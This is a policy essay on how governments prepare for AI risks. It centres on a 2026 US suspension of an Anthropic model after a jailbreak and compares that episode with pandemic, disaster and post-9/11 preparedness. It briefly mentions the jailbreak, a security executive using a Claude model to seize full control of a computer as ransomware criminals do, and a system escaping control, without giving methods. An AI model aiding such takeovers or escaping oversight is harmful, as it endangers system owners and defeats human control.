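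The government continued to influence later model releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials finished the voluntary review framework in early August but were still keeping it secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system. Access to powerful models nevertheless widened during the autumn. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September, and in October Anthropic opened its strongest models to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access. By December Congress had still not passed a law governing the administration's control over access.

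### What caused the crackdown

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) blame a lack of preparation. They argue that a government without testing staff, agreed standards or defences against misuse can do little except ban a dangerous model or live with it. They consider Mythos an easy case because software companies could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, perhaps within a few weeks. A model that helped people design biological weapons would be much harder to handle, since vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to produce.

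The events of June fit this account because officials and Anthropic had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without one. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was wildly disproportionate. White House officials maintained that the jailbreak gave users dangerous abilities. The two sides worked on a framework for judging future jailbreaks only after the ban.

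The government also had no law designed for the purpose and relied on export controls. Charlie Bullock, one of the two proponents of radical optionality, told Herrera and Nolan that the government's letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The powers the government cited were never meant for AI systems that the public can use online, and American courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech.

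However, the government had some expertise. It had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. The NSA, which has plenty of technical staff, was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. One reason was a dispute over who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, which the administration approved, and later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A clear rule about who had to approve new customers might have settled that dispute, but more testers would not have.

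Another possible explanation is politics and personal hostility. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to get regulations that suited it. The company had also fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the ban was connected to the Pentagon dispute, and officials called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

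Hostility towards Anthropic does not fully explain the officials' actions, because OpenAI had to limit its new models too. Nine days earlier, at an international summit on 17 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump while Anthropic's Dario Amodei sat across the room. Hostility may still explain why OpenAI could negotiate a gradual release while Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, although Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable voluntarily probably contributed.

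The explanations are compatible, because personal relationships matter more when there are no written rules. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that passing the government's review depended at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety. But one episode can't show how much better a prepared government would have done, especially since the same people might have run it.

The crackdown may also have made companies less willing to report dangers. One Amazon engineer said that employees joked about having "snitched" on Anthropic. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that an executive whose company discovers a dangerous biological ability in its next model might now hesitate to tell the White House. The government would then have less time to prepare defences.

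### Britain's influenza plan

COVID-19 was a much larger test of preparation. In 2019 many experts considered Britain one of the best-prepared countries in the world. Its pandemic strategy, written in 2011, assumed an influenza virus. In the worst case, half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those people would die. The planners thought stopping such a virus from spreading would be practically impossible, so they concentrated on treating patients and keeping essential services running.

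This left Britain with large stocks of antiviral drugs that did not work against the coronavirus, and with little preparation for mass testing or lockdowns. Its emergency stockpile held no protective gowns, although advisers had recommended in 2019 that it include them. A public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett, a former judge, concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that the government had virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as it was needed.

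Rehearsing for a pandemic helped the UK less than it should have. In October 2016, more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise showed that the country's plans were inadequate, but officials had carried out fewer than half of its 22 recommendations by the time COVID-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal.

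One piece of work after the exercise did prove useful. Officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, and they adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. Drafting laws before a crisis, as Caleb Watney recommends for AI, can evidently save time even when the crisis differs from the one they were drafted for.

South Korea had prepared in a more general way. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a related virus, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then changed the law to let laboratories use unapproved tests in an emergency. It authorised its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when it knew of fewer than 20 cases. By the end of that year fewer than 1,000 people in South Korea had died of the disease, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, whose population is about 30% larger.

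South Korea also had recent experience of an outbreak and a public used to wearing masks, so its testing law explains only part of its success. But the contrast suggests it is better to prepare abilities that are useful in many crises, such as approving a test quickly, than to write a detailed plan for a single crisis.

### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

Comparisons of two countries can mislead, so researchers have looked for patterns across many countries. Most used the Global Health Security Index, which three organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published in October 2019. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Both went on to have many more Covid-19 deaths per person than several countries with lower scores.

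Enoch Abbey and colleagues compared rich countries in 2020 and found that the index did not predict how well they had responded to COVID-19. Some early studies even found that countries with higher scores had more deaths. Preparation may still have helped, because prepared countries record more of their deaths. Suppose a virus kills 200 people per 100,000 in a prepared country that records 90% of the deaths, and 300 per 100,000 in an unprepared country that records 20%. The official death rates would be 180 and 60 per 100,000, so preparation would appear to triple the death rate when it had cut it by a third. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people.

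In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems by comparing age-adjusted *excess deaths*, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, in 183 countries. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Some of the researchers had helped create the index and so had an interest in defending it. Independent confirmation would be more persuasive.

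A large study in *The Lancet* in 2022 reached a different conclusion. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators estimated infections, including unreported ones, in 177 countries and adjusted death rates for age and other factors. They found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries with more trust, however, had fewer infections. If this association were causal, raising people's trust in one another to Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%, and raising trust in government to Denmark's level would have reduced them by about 13%.

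The two larger studies measured different outcomes, and both compared countries that differ in many other ways. Preparation may well have saved lives, but these scores poorly predicted which governments would do well. The index recorded whether a country had laboratories, laws and plans, but could not measure whether its leaders would use them. The framework that Gandhi and colleagues are developing to assess countries' readiness for AI shocks may have the same weakness.

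### What prevention saves and who gets the credit

The evidence is more encouraging for natural disasters. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences, a research organisation that the US Congress established, estimated that federal grants for reducing disaster damage had saved about $6 for every $1 spent. The grants paid for work such as moving houses off flood plains and strengthening buildings against earthquakes. The institute estimated that adopting modern building codes saved about $11 for every $1.

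These figures come from models of future floods, storms and earthquakes, so they depend on assumptions about how often disasters will happen. Many of the projects also had to pass a cost-benefit test to receive a grant, so their average return probably exceeds what a hasty new programme would achieve. Returns on preparing for AI would be harder to estimate, because there are no records of AI overloading a court system comparable to the centuries of flood records that engineers use.

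Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated an even higher return. They compared disaster spending, damage and presidential votes in American counties across elections from 1988 to 2004, and concluded that $1 of preparedness spending saved about $15 in later damage. Preparedness budgets were small, so extra dollars might save less if the government spent much more.

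Their main finding was that voters rewarded the president's party for money spent on relief after a disaster, but not for money spent on preparing for one. Politicians therefore have little reason to make an investment that pays for itself many times over, and even less when the benefit is likely to come after they leave office. If a town has a 5% chance of a serious flood each year, a mayor who pays for a flood wall has only about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of seeing it protect anybody during a four-year term.

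The result also helps explain why the government was unready for Mythos. Voters would hardly have noticed if officials had spent 2025 writing standards for jailbreaks, but everyone noticed when officials took a dangerous-looking model off the market. A public body with its own long-term budget, like the Dutch Delta Programme, is less exposed to this problem.

### What governments did after 9/11

Governments can also do harm in the name of preventing the next attack. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. The act made it much easier for the government to search records and monitor communications. Many of its provisions were proposals the Justice Department had wanted for years. This is a reason to worry about having bills ready for a crisis, because a crisis makes bad drafts easier to pass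 as well as good ones.

The government later relied on one section of the law to collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. It kept the programme secret until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed it in 2013. The next year the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

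Airport security also put some travelers at greater risk by leading them to drive, which is much more dangerous per mile than flying on a commercial airline. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the attacks because people drove instead of flying. Fear, rather than any new rule, probably caused most of these deaths.

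Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2007) separated the effect of the rules from that of fear. Airports introduced compulsory screening of checked baggage at different times, so the economists could compare passenger numbers at each airport before and after screening began. They estimated that screening cut passenger numbers by about 6%, and that about 129 more people died on the roads in the last three months of 2002 as a result. Over a full year, that rate would have meant about 516 deaths, roughly twice the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. The estimate of road deaths relies on earlier research into how many people drive when they don't fly, and nobody knows how many attacks the screening prevented.

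Restricting one AI model can also push people towards another. While Fable was unavailable, the head of a security company told Fortune that he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a computer completely, as ransomware criminals do. RANE warned that limits on American models could help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad. A government that judged the June ban only by how many people stopped using Fable would miss both effects.

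### The crisis ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments keep some of the powers they gain in emergencies. He studied the United States from the late 19th century, especially the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis the federal government expanded quickly, then shrank afterwards, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. Higgs compared this to a *ratchet*, which turns easily in one direction and resists turning back.

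He gave several reasons. Governments create agencies during a crisis, and the agencies' staff and clients want them to continue. Courts approve emergency measures, which become precedents. People also get used to the government doing more and stop objecting. In 1917, for example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to restrict commerce with Germany and its allies. The law stayed in force after the war, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close every bank in the country for several days. The officials who applied export controls to Fable in 2026 similarly used a power that Congress had created for something else.

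Spending figures fit the theory less well. Federal spending rose from about 10% of American national income in 1940 to about 41% in 1945, then fell to about 11% by 1948. Higgs argued that spending is a poor measure, because a law can give officials great authority at little expense. He may be right, but it is hard to measure authority or to know how much government would have grown without the wars.

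Expiry dates on emergency powers have had mixed results. Congress set 16 sections of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, but later made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, which was used to collect phone records, lapsed in 2020, almost 19 years after the September 11 attacks. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on keeping them. Most expired in March 2022. The pandemic had visibly eased by then, whereas nobody can say when the danger of terrorism is over. The danger from AI is more like terrorism in this respect, so emergency powers over AI would probably be hard to end.

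### Objections to building new capacity

Winter and Bullock propose that governments build up the ability to regulate AI. One objection they answer is that regulators with new tools will look for reasons to use them. They accept that this could happen, but think it short-sighted to prevent bad regulation by keeping regulators weak. They would rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, and point out that most of their recommended measures help the government gather information rather than give orders.

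The Mythos episode supports part of this reply. Officials had no law specifically for blocking AI models, but they blocked one anyway, using a power unsuited to the task. However, the crackdown came from the White House, so White House oversight would not have prevented it. Gathering information can also make regulation easier. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the June executive order rejects compulsory licensing but creates a benchmark that a compulsory system would need.

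An invented example shows how better testing could lead to more mistakes. Suppose companies release 50 models a year and one is dangerous. An unprepared government examines only five models that caused alarm, all of them harmless, and wrongly blocks one. A prepared government tests all 50 and wrongly blocks 4% of the 49 harmless ones, or about two. Its error rate on harmless models is a fifth of the unprepared government's, but it blocks twice as many of them because it tests so many more. It is also far more likely to catch the dangerous model, which may well be worth the extra mistake. If not, the government could require stronger evidence before it blocks a model.

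Another objection is that flexible government weakens democratic consent. An agency can update rules faster than Congress, especially if it does not have to ask the public for comments, but voters have less control over it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off but reply that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something far less democratic, such as the sudden takeover of AI development that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted.

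That is plausible, but the White House's 2026 framework for testing AI models shows that governments can also build capacity undemocratically. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the finished document was still unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that a coalition from the left and right asked the administration to release it. Most open-source developers, unlike the big AI companies, had not read the rules and so could not easily challenge them.

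The most serious objection, as Winter and Bullock recognize, is that officials could abuse their control over AI to entrench themselves or punish opponents. Winter and Bullock therefore left broad emergency powers off their list, even though a government might need such powers to stop a system that had escaped control.

They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, the Trump administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. The government had never applied that label to an American business, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

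Winter and Bullock think the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company for a legal position in a negotiation. But they point out that in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to cut an AI company out of military systems immediately. A law that allows such a cutoff will usually make that kind of punishment possible too.

One of their proposals is for governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would partly address the worry of Hammond and his co-authors about ministries run by obedient software. But it would not have settled the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that might have been legal.

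A government can abuse its influence over companies even where it has no formal power. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that lacked a proper legal basis. But a company has to sue first, and one that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to comply. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to review models before release could demand concessions, including restrictions on the content the models may produce.

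### Power moving to the security agencies

In *Locked Down*, an essay from the late summer of 2026, Anton Leicht argues that governments will not leave a technology with major military uses in private hands. He thinks they are partly justified, because the dangers are real. He is more worried that control will pass to intelligence agencies, which work in secret and can claim that only they understand the threat.

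Leicht expects this to happen gradually. Companies already consult the administration before important releases, even where no law requires it, because they fear something worse. Once the NSA sees every powerful model first, it won't need a formal veto to delay a release, because its staff can take longer over the tests or ask for another meeting. Each new scare then adds a restriction, and critics get only part of it removed, much as in Higgs's ratchet. AI could make these restrictions last, since a government could use the best models to monitor everyone else's chips and software.

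Some later events fit his forecast. In August, the deputy director of the NSA said the agency wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But restrictions did not simply keep building after June, since several very capable models went on sale in the autumn. Although security agencies have gained power, the three main bills on advanced AI before Congress in December would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, a civilian agency.

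Leicht does not think opponents can stop the trend, so he recommends ways to spread the power. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved because Congress can supervise them more easily. He would protect whistleblowers, including those on joint projects between AI companies and the military. He also wants independent evaluators to become good enough at testing models that intelligence agencies cannot claim to be the only experts.

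Leicht wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, even if a better one may be possible later. He favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill that provides for independent evaluators, and fears that a law written during a crisis would give the president more power, as the PATRIOT Act did. His view differs from the usual argument for waiting until people know more about AI. The best time to write limits on emergency powers may be before an emergency, when lawmakers do not know which company or party those limits will protect.

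### Powers to know, to advise and to compel

Arguments about whether governments should build capacity often group together powers that carry quite different risks. The power to find out what a model can do is less dangerous than the power to ban it, and the two need different safeguards.

| Power | Example | Possible abuse | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know | Requiring test results or examining a model before release | Leaking secrets, or delaying a release by never finishing the tests | Confidentiality rules, a firm deadline, and access for civilian agencies and Congress |
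| To advise | Publishing warnings and accident reports | Threatening a company in private and calling it advice | Published reasons, and advisers who do not award government contracts |
| To compel | Blocking a release or ordering a shutdown | Punishing a company for its politics, or keeping the power after the danger has passed | A threshold set in law, written reasons, quick review by a court, and automatic expiry |

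Watney would model an investigator of AI accidents on the National Transportation Safety Board, which shows how much a government can do by investigating and advising. The board can demand evidence but cannot order an airline to change anything. It publishes its recommendations, and the Transportation Department must reply within 90 days. The law also keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less afraid of what an investigation will find. An equivalent board for AI could have examined the Fable jailbreak and told the public whether Amazon or Anthropic was right.

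A firm deadline would stop a power to know from becoming a veto. The June order mentions up to 30 days. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in 30 days but about 68% in 90, so a company whose review kept overrunning could fall well behind its rivals. But a deadline could also allow a dangerous model to be released before testers finish. To delay the release further, officials should have to use a power to compel, and meet its stricter conditions, instead of quietly extending the tests.

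Courts can review emergency action without making it too slow. In American intelligence work, the attorney general can already authorise urgent wiretapping and then has seven days to apply to a court for approval. A similar rule for AI would let officials halt a model within hours. The Fable ban lasted 18 days, and Anthropic complained that the letter imposing it gave no details of the danger. Under a seven-day rule, the government would have had to explain its evidence to a judge by 19 June or let the model return.
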